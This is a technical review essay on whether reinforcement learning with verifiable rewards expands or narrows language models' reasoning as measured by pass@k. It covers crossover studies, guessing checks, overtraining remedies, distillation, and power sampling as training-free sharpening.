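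At step 150, though, GRPO was still a point ahead of the starting model on MATH500 at k = 256, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance. Yue and colleagues also compared six RLVR algorithms, and the GRPO scores there match those at step 150. All six were ahead of the starting model on MATH500 at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the Omni-MATH test set, Reinforce++ scored 69.7 and the starting model scored 69.1. PPO and RLOO were level with the starting model, and DAPO was lowest at 67.0. Moderate training can therefore greatly improve pass@1 with almost no loss at k = 256.

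Yue and colleagues also measured how far each algorithm's pass@1 fell short of the starting model's pass@256. If RLVR turned every occasional success into a reliable one, this gap would be zero. On the Omni-MATH test set, the gap was 41 to 45 points for all six algorithms. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from making full use of what the starting model can do, although part of the gap may come from lucky guesses, which training shouldn't make reliable.

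Adding a small penalty during training for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@128, but this run stopped after 220 steps because of its cost. Pass@256 fell with longer training in the main experiment, so some of the improvement may come from stopping early.

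### Which problems change

Yue and colleagues list which of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each 7B model solved at least once. The base model solved 23, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those and no others, a gap of 13.3 percentage points. On a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, losing four and gaining one.

Neither list is strong evidence by itself. If each problem that changed were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four AIME changes would go the same way one time in eight, and the five changes on the other list would split at least as unevenly as four to one more than a third of the time. Some of the lost problems may also have been missed by chance.

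Histograms of success rates on Minerva show that, after RLVR, the 7B model solved more problems nearly 100% of the time and fewer around 10% or 20% of the time, which explains its higher pass@1. But there were also more problems that it never solved. Training thus seems to have made the model reliable on many problems, while making correct answers very rare or impossible on a smaller number.

A histogram doesn't show how the success rate on any particular problem changed, and the rate before training is a poor predictor of the rate afterward. Yang describes two AIME 2024 problems that ProRL's starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

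### Did the starting model already have the solutions?

Yue and colleagues argue that the RLVR models' reasoning was already present in their base models. Part of their evidence comes from perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The 7B base model and its RLVR version each generated 16 answers to each of two AIME 2024 problems. All the answers were then scored by their perplexity under the base model. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means its average uncertainty per token was that of a coin toss. The RLVR answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model gave their tokens relatively high probability.

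Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a rare but essential step. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20, and one crucial token then becomes a one-in-a-million choice. The perplexity rises only to about 1.22, yet the base model would take that step once in a million attempts. Low perplexity shows that the base model gives the tokens high probability on average, but not that it would produce the solution within a realistic number of samples.

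Drawing more samples from the starting model is a more direct test. AceReason's developers reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues drew more samples from the starting model, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. The starting model could therefore already solve all four problems before RLVR. But someone limited to 64 attempts still gains a lot when a solution that took thousands of samples becomes common. Yang's results also favour AceReason at such sample counts.

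Yue and colleagues argue that, over millions of training samples, RLVR may find a solution with a one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 chance of being sampled, but is extremely unlikely to find one with a one in ten billion chance.

### Why distillation lifts the whole curve

Distillation trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained with RLVR and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k measured.

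The likely reason is the source of the training examples. RLVR reinforces only what the model samples, and a one-in-a-million solution will appear in about one of every 125,000 groups of eight answers. A teacher's trace contains the solution from the start, and fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the trace, even those the student was very unlikely to choose. In the two-problem example, a good teacher could raise the success rate on both A and B.

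The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model also learned from a much stronger teacher. That teacher, DeepSeek-R1, gained part of its ability through reinforcement learning, so reasoning that is new to the student may have come from the teacher's RLVR training.

In a more controlled comparison, Yang trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a pool of 8,000 problems, and a fifth with supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 problems in the pool that had reference solutions. Yang then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with k up to 4,096. All four GRPO versions fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did at k = 4,096, though only one of these crossovers met the criterion for being established. The fine-tuned version stayed ahead of the starting model at every k and solved 24 more problems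 at k = 4,096. At k = 1, however, it gained only 12 percentage points over the starting model, compared with 23 for one of the GRPO versions.

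## Judging whether the crossover shows a loss of ability

Yue and colleagues interpret the crossovers as evidence that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. But the starting model may be guessing, the crossovers may occur at too many attempts to matter, or particular training recipes may cause the narrowing rather than RLVR itself.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess that blindly, and both models in a comparison get credit for their correct guesses. But if RLVR makes a model guess less, its pass@k at large k could fall without any loss of reasoning ability.

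Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a metric they call CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The metric uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts a sample as correct only if both the final answer and the reasoning are right. Suppose 6 of 1,024 samples reach the right answer but only one uses valid reasoning. Ordinary pass@100 is then 46%, and CoT-Pass@100 is 9.8%.

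Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution three times. They also read some of the rejected solutions and agreed with the judge. In one, the base model reached the correct answer of 480 even though it treated a rhombus as a square and placed the intersection of its diagonals on a curve instead of at the origin, where the question had put it.

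On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with or overtook the RLVR model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RLVR model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model can't have memorised those answers.

The result doesn't extend to every benchmark or model. On MATH500 and AMC23, the base model could solve most problems properly given enough attempts, so RLVR made less difference. On Minerva, the RLVR model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training on mathematics problems with integer answers, since Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers. They also tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On AIME, there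 was no clear gap between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and its starting model at large k, even with the reasoning checked.

At large k, a single mistaken verdict by the judge can determine whether a problem counts as solved. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 20 of its samples, and the judge checks each solution three times, wrongly accepting 5% of flawed solutions on each check. If a solution needs to pass only one check, there is a 95% chance that at least one flawed solution is accepted. If it must pass all three, the chance is 0.25%. But the stricter rule also rejects more valid solutions. If each check wrongly rejects 30% of them, requiring all three would reject 66%.

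Wen and colleagues sensibly report results under both rules and under a majority rule. These calculations assume that errors in the three checks are independent, but one model reading the same solution three times will often repeat its mistake. The judge's instructions also list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a model that writes terse but sound solutions could score too low.

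They also have some evidence that doesn't rely on the judge. They fine-tuned the base model on solutions from different stages of RLVR, and solutions from the final model raised its pass@1 on AIME nearly to the RLVR model's level. Even solutions that the judge marked as flawed helped more when they came from later in training. This suggests that RLVR improved the reasoning, but the experiment measures only pass@1, and nobody disputes that RLVR improves pass@1.

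Why would a reward for correct answers improve reasoning at all? Wen and colleagues assume that valid reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share q of the samples have valid reasoning, GRPO's standardised scores average

valid reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ  
flawed reasoning: −q(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, these come to +1.64 and −0.41, so training favours valid reasoning without ever checking it. The pressure stops once every sampled answer is correct, because all the scores are then zero. In their own training run, the model answered many of the training questions correctly almost every time after 400 steps, but on the median question only about 70% of those correct answers had valid reasoning. RLVR had reduced guessing but not eliminated it.

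Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. Their hand checks on GSM8K found a valid solution from each model for nearly all of the hardest solved problems, and their checks on hard image problems found one from each model for 7 of 8. For AIME 2024, they had the 7B base model answer each question many times without any reasoning, then discarded the questions it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, as these were probably guessable. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 questions were similar to those for the full set.

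These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues because the AIME checks used a pair of 7B models trained with a simpler recipe. Guessing seems to explain the DAPO crossover on AIME if the judge is reliable, but it probably doesn't explain all the crossovers on easier mathematics.

Code provides better evidence on this question because guesses rarely pass unit tests, but the results differ by model. Yue and colleagues found crossovers for CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder-14B. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B on six versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 samples per problem, and it clearly beat its starting model on most of them. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead of the same starting model on the newest version. At large k, its entire lead came from medium and hard problems. Guessing can't explain why the results differ, so the cause must be the models or how their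 developers trained them.

### What 256 attempts can show

Even random tokens would succeed eventually, so no value of k naturally reveals a model's "true" ability. Yue and colleagues instead use numbers of samples that are practical to draw. This is reasonable, but it means their claim about ability is about what a model can solve within that many samples. The table shows what different sample budgets can detect.

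| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@256 | Pass@10,000 | Average attempts until a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2 |
| 1% | 92.4% | 100.0% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 100.0% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 63.2% | 10,000 |

If RLVR cuts the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls by about 70 points while pass@10,000 barely changes. A fall in pass@256 therefore shows that the model has become less likely to solve some problems within a few hundred attempts, not that it has lost the solutions altogether. Pass@256 also misses large improvements, since it stays at about 100% when the success rate rises from 5% to 95%.

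Those improvements can matter a lot. A problem that takes 100 attempts on average needs 100 times the compute of one solved on the first try, and it needs a verifier to recognise the success. Reliability also compounds in longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model can't check its work along the way, and each step succeeds 10% of the time. The model then completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Pass@256 on any single step would be about 100% both before and after training, so it wouldn't show this improvement.

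Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. For someone who can draw only a few samples, or has no verifier, a model whose crossover is at k = 100 is the better model. The loss matters to people who draw hundreds of samples and can check them, and to developers who want to train the model further on problems it now almost never solves.

### Is the training recipe to blame?

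*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, suggested that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain and stopped before the model could explore properly. It trained a model for longer and reported new reasoning patterns. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so the experiment can't show how far RLVR takes a model beyond its base model. An early chart used pass@16, and a gain at k = 16 is no evidence against a crossover at larger k. In some plots, the final model did worse than an intermediate checkpoint at very large k. Yang's retest of ProRL found a crossover.

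*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that standard recipes train for too long on problems the model can already solve. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes (epochs) over about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

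To find which updates lowered pass@256, the study trained versions that each learned only from problems with a particular number of correct answers among the eight. Learning only from problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on the two difficult benchmarks tested. Learning from problems with more correct answers tended to lower it, and the decline grew with that number.

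When all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong, a model can't learn from them under GRPO, because their standardised scores are all zero. This experiment instead gave each wrong answer a score of −1, which makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including any correct solutions the model hasn't sampled. The model could also already solve many of these problems some of the time. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, although its pass@256 is almost 100%. The gain in pass@256 therefore doesn't show that the model found solutions its base model could never produce.

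The same study followed 976 test problems through ordinary RLVR. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 samples. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of these, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, a net loss of 114 problems, or 11.7 percentage points.

Chance accounts for some of this movement. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and there is one success across both sets of 256 samples, it is equally likely to fall in either set. The probability that all of c successes fall in the later set is

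C(256, c) / C(512, c)

which is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Of the 38 problems gained, only three had five or more successes after training, and with hundreds of problems in the test, three such cases could be luck. Of the 152 lost, 32 had five or more successes before training. The evidence that ordinary RLVR loses problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gains them.

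Two remedies in the study, early stopping and Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), preserve most of the benefit. BBG gives 67% of the weight to problems with no successes among the eight answers and ignores those with four or more successes. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@256. The RLVR rows use a variant that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones, and BBG builds on the same variant.

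| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| RLVR, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| RLVR, stopped after 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG keeps most of the gain in pass@1 and removes the loss at k = 256. At k = 256, it never beats the base model by more than 0.4 points except on AIME 2025, where a ten-point difference is three questions. It therefore does more to prevent losses than to extend what the model can solve. Each method had only one training run. The scoring accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right, without checking the reasoning, so the guessing objection applies here too.

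In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (July 2026) also locates the losses in problems that the starting model rarely solves. Zhou calls a problem "boundary" if the starting model's success rate is between about 0.2% and 10%. In Zhou's account, ordinary GRPO samples too few correct answers to these problems to reinforce them, while updates on other problems change the parameters that those answers depend on. Zhou's remedy is to draw eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. Training proceeds as usual if any of the eight is correct; otherwise, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour on that problem.

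Over three training runs on Omni-MATH, this raised pass@1 from 25.1% with ordinary GRPO to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The starting model's pass@256 was 69.1%. The explanation is plausible, but the figures need confirmation. On both benchmarks, Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the starting model and one GRPO run are identical to those Yue and colleagues published for their starting model and step 150, although Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates. The paper also reports an average of 654 boundary problems lost per GRPO run but only 201 problems lost overall, which can't both be right if they count the same set. Because of these problems, the paper shouldn't count as an independent replication.

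The two remedies also treat the hardest problems in opposite ways. BBG concentrates training on problems with no observed success, while Zhou keeps the model unchanged on them. Both could work if the losses come mainly from unchecked sharpening on other problems, but no experiment has compared them directly.

The largest reported gains at k = 256 come from a method that adds outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training on five models. In each round, they:

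1. Sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find out how hard it was for the current model.
2. Fine-tuned the model on solutions from a teacher to 20 problems, half of them just within its reach and half just beyond it.
3. Ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

Combining RLVR with a little distillation raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions can introduce methods that the model would never have sampled, so the gain is evidence for the combination, not for RLVR alone. Most of the starting models had already been post-trained.

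Some of the starting scores look too low to reflect the models' real ability. Cai and colleagues report a pass@256 of 23.3% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 73.3% with 1,024 samples. Cai and colleagues also report a pass@1 of 15.2% on MATH500 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning. A tight length limit or a strict answer format could produce such low scores. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced.

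Together, these experiments make it unlikely that every form of RLVR must reduce pass@k at large k. The effect seems to depend on how long training runs, which problems it uses and how it handles failures. The experiments give much weaker evidence that RLVR alone adds many solutions that were previously out of practical reach.

### When the curves don't cross

Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. Both models used thinking mode, with up to 96,000 tokens per answer and 128 samples per question. Polaris ran at T = 1.4, as its developers recommend. It had the higher pass@k at every k, with a wide lead at k = 1 that narrowed as k grew.

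They then pooled Qwen3-4B's samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4. With these samples, Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 questions, the same number as Polaris. Neither model solved question 14 or 15. Qwen3-4B also failed question 28, and Polaris failed question 13. If the temperatures were 0.1 apart, as in the rest of the study, Qwen3-4B had about 14 times as many samples as Polaris. The result shows that Qwen3-4B could reach the same score with more attempts, but not how much of the improvement came from varying the temperature.

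The missing crossover is weak evidence against the pattern that Yue and colleagues described. Their AIME curves went up to k = 1,024, and a gap that is narrowing at k = 128 could still close or reverse at larger k. More importantly, Qwen3-4B is a post-trained model, not a base model. Its extensive post-training, which included training to reason at length, may have removed some of the variety that helps a base model at large k. The comparison therefore measures what a second round of reinforcement learning adds to a model that could already reason well.

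All of these tests use models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that a model answers in one attempt. Agents that act over many turns might behave differently. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR stays close to the starting model because nearly every answer it samples follows patterns from earlier training, and answers that depart from those patterns usually fail and earn no reward. An agent that can revise its work using feedback from its environment may find solutions that it would never have written in a single attempt.

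### A checklist for a claimed crossover

Before treating a crossover as evidence that training removed an ability:

1. Find out what the starting model was. If it had already had post-training, the comparison can't show how the trained model differs from its base model.
2. Check that both models could finish their answers and had a suitable prompt. Very low scores for a model known to be strong are a warning sign.
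3. Look for an uncertainty band around the whole difference between the curves, and for several times more samples than the k at which they cross.
4. Ask whether each model had a temperature that suits it at that k. The same setting can favour one of them.
5. For problems with only a few correct answers, have someone read the reasoning without knowing which model wrote it. Prefer tasks with strong unit tests or proof checkers, where guessing rarely works.
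6. Count the problems gained and lost separately, and draw fresh samples for those that changed. A problem that went from one success to none tells you almost nothing.
7. Compare several checkpoints and more than one training run. If an early checkpoint has most of the gain in pass@1 and little of the loss, the problem is probably overtraining.
8. State the budget in the conclusion. "Solves fewer problems within 256 attempts" is a claim that the data can support, while "can no longer solve them" needs far more samples or a direct test of the missing solutions.

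## Sharpening a base model without training it

If RLVR only sharpens a base model, by moving probability toward answers the model already favours, sharper sampling from the base model should give the same results without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and came within four points of two GRPO-trained models on MATH500. Later tests with other RLVR models and harder problems found larger gaps.

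### Sharpening tokens or whole answers

The usual way to sharpen a model's output is to lower the temperature T, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results at each step. Whole-answer sharpening raises the probability of each complete answer to a power a, then rescales once so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The two methods are not equivalent even when a = 1/T because, as *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) points out, temperature rescales at every token.

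Suppose a model begins its answer with opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40% of the time. A leads to ten equally likely endings, and B leads to one. Each answer starting with A then has a probability of 6%, and the single answer starting with B has a probability of 40%.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Token-level sharpening, T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
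| Whole-answer sharpening, a = 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Token-level flattening, T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Whole-answer flattening, a = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A leads to ten equally likely answers while B leads to only one. Token-level sharpening squares 0.6 and 0.4, which raises A's share to about 0.69 after renormalizing. Whole-answer sharpening instead squares the probability of each complete answer. The ten answers through A then contribute 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the one through B contributes 0.4² = 0.16, so B becomes more likely than A. Flattening has the opposite effects, shrinking A's lead when applied to tokens and widening it when applied to whole answers.

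Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the difference:

whole-answer odds of A against B = token-level odds × exp((1 − a)(H_A − H_B))

H is the Rényi entropy of the endings, which measures how spread out they are. It equals ln N for N equally likely endings. At a = 2, the correction here is 1/10, which reduces the odds in favour of A from 2.25:1 to 0.225:1.

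Karan and Du argue that whole-answer sharpening suits reasoning, because a wrong step often leaves a model with many unlikely continuations and no good one. That is plausible, but a sound idea that the model can word in ten ways may also have many unlikely continuations, and sharpening would penalise it too.

### How power sampling works

Rescaling exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Their method, power sampling, uses a = 4 and writes answers of up to 3,072 tokens in blocks of 192:

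1. Write the next block at T = 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block, again at T = 0.25.
3. Compute R = [p(new)^a × q(old)] / [p(old)^a × q(new)]. Here p is the base model's probability for the text at T = 1, and q is the probability of writing the replaced part at T = 0.25.
4. Keep the new version if R is at least 1. Otherwise, keep it with probability R.
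5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go on to the next block.

In the example, with a = 2 and rewrites at T = 0.5, a proposed switch from an answer through A to the one through B has R = 10, so the sampler always accepts it. A switch back has R = 0.1, so the sampler accepts it one time in ten. Over a long enough run, the sampler spends 18% of its time on A, as it should. No step checks whether an answer is correct.

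### Accuracy against GRPO

Karan and Du tested three models, taking one final answer per question. GPQA is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GRPO versions had been trained on the MATH training problems.

| Model | Benchmark | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
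| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

MATH500 is the fairest comparison, since GRPO trained on that kind of problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO gained 28.9 points over sampling at T = 1, and power sampling gained 25.2. But lowering the temperature to 0.25 gained 19.4, so most of the improvement was possible without whole-answer sharpening.

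The lead on HumanEval is less informative, because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. The Phi results are even weaker evidence about RLVR in general. GRPO training barely improved Phi's MATH500 score and made the model worse at code, so almost any reasonable sampling method would have beaten it. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also already been post-trained, so it isn't a base model.

On MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1, and its curve met the base model's at large k. This is a practical advantage, but it is also evidence against treating RLVR as the same kind of sharpening, because if GRPO had produced the a = 4 distribution, its pass@k should have looked like power sampling's. A larger a doesn't obviously explain the difference, since accuracy on MATH500 was highest at a = 4.

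Power sampling generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. With a fixed block size, this multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so it would be about 88 for answers ten times as long.

### Faster versions

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, replaced the repeated rewriting with sampling ahead from possible next tokens. They showed that sharpening whole answers gives each next token its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on its continuations. In the example, A gets 0.36 × 0.1 and B gets 0.16 × 1. Their method estimates this factor by sampling eight continuations for each of eight likely next tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's algorithm. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the times were 0.36 and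 4.1 minutes.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the rewriting but skipped blocks in which the model was nearly certain of every token. In the other blocks, they concentrated on the uncertain tokens. Their method ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original algorithm in the same software. They also collected published results for Power-SMC, which develops many partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones.

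| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Look-ahead | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Power-SMC | 74.2 | 58.5 | 34.9 |
| Uncertainty-guided, rewriting any block | 75.8 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| Uncertainty-guided, rewriting the current block | 75.4 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| Majority vote over 16 samples | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
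| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

A score on HumanEval or GPQA has a standard error of three to four points, and the uncertainty-guided scores come from the best of four settings. The speed gains are therefore much clearer than the accuracy gains. Majority voting, which Ji and colleagues included as a baseline, did best on MATH500.

Tomihari and Sato moved the extra computation into training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power-sampled answers to 500 problems, without checking which answers were correct. At T = 0.25, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 68.3% to 72.2%, about the same as the 71.4% they measured for power sampling.

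### Does the sharpened distribution deserve the credit?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) questions why these methods work. It found that the samplers don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute. Karan and Du's algorithm increasingly behaved like a search that accepts a rewrite whenever it is more probable. In Power-SMC, 64 partial answers shrank to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens.

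They then tried a cruder method that never aims for the sharpened distribution. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable of 16 partial answers and copies them. They also fine-tuned models directly toward the a = 4 distribution, which approximated it much more closely than the samplers did. These are the MATH500 scores:

| Model | T = 0.25 | Power-SMC | Keep the most probable | Fine-tuned toward a = 4 |
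| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

The crude method nearly matched Power-SMC, so selecting probable text seems to explain most of the gain on MATH500. The closer approximation clearly beat low-temperature sampling only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also improved from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. Phi gained 1.9 points on MATH500, which could be chance, and did not improve on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues conclude that accurate sharpening helps only when the model already suits the task.

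Tomihari and Sato explain that sharpening helps as long as correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, and hurts when they tend to be less probable. Their result is equivalent to Jeong's formula for whole-answer temperature.

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B failed because its answers became far too short. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so sharpening over whole answers favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer is 2.9 times as probable as a twenty-token one, and sharpening with a = 4 raises that ratio to 68.

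Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found the same problem in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the answers that were most probable under the original model. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%. When they computed probabilities over a fixed length, the final model scored 60.0%. Rewarding correct answers instead gave 66.9% with no collapse.

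Sharpening doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Talwar and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward a = 1.5 raised its pass@k on MATH500 at large k, although stronger sharpening lowered it. They suggest that mild sharpening brings out correct reasoning that the model rarely samples at a = 1. Part of the gain could also come from fewer stray tokens, in which case sampling at an ordinary temperature of about 0.67 might achieve some of it.

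### Harder problems and stronger training

On AIME and another mathematics competition, Mittal and colleagues found that power sampling from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness improved accuracy. The model had already been post-trained, so we can't infer from this result what sharpening does to a base model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did use a base model for their main test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared it with power sampling from the same base model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for both. On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from RLVR, and between 19% and 27% for two other models. On AIME it gave no consistent gain:

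| Model and year | T = 0.6 | T = 0 | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Zhang and colleagues' results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Karan and Du measured gains from T = 1, where base models do badly, while Zhang and colleagues started from T = 0.6. The baseline can't explain the whole difference, because power sampling still recovered 61% of GRPO's remaining advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when measured from T = 0.25.

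The AIME result may also reflect a failing sampler. Under power sampling, the share of answers without a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more answers ended in repetition. Exact whole-answer sharpening might do better, or might produce answers that are too short.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They generated text with the base model, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the GRPO model's token. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the GRPO model usually did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

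Token temperature can't reproduce those changes because it never alters which token is most likely. Whole-answer sharpening can change the most likely token, as the switch from A to B shows, so the experiment doesn't rule it out.

The mixed text also kept more variety. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the GRPO model and 61.6% for the base model, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Much of RLVR's gain in accuracy may therefore be possible without the usual loss of variety.

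### What this supports about RLVR

The evidence supports a limited version of the sharpening claim, that sampling alone can recover a good part of RLVR's first-attempt gain on problems where the base model's correct answers are already fairly probable. This fits the perplexity evidence from Yue and colleagues that RLVR answers are fairly probable under the base model. RLVR may also have other effects.

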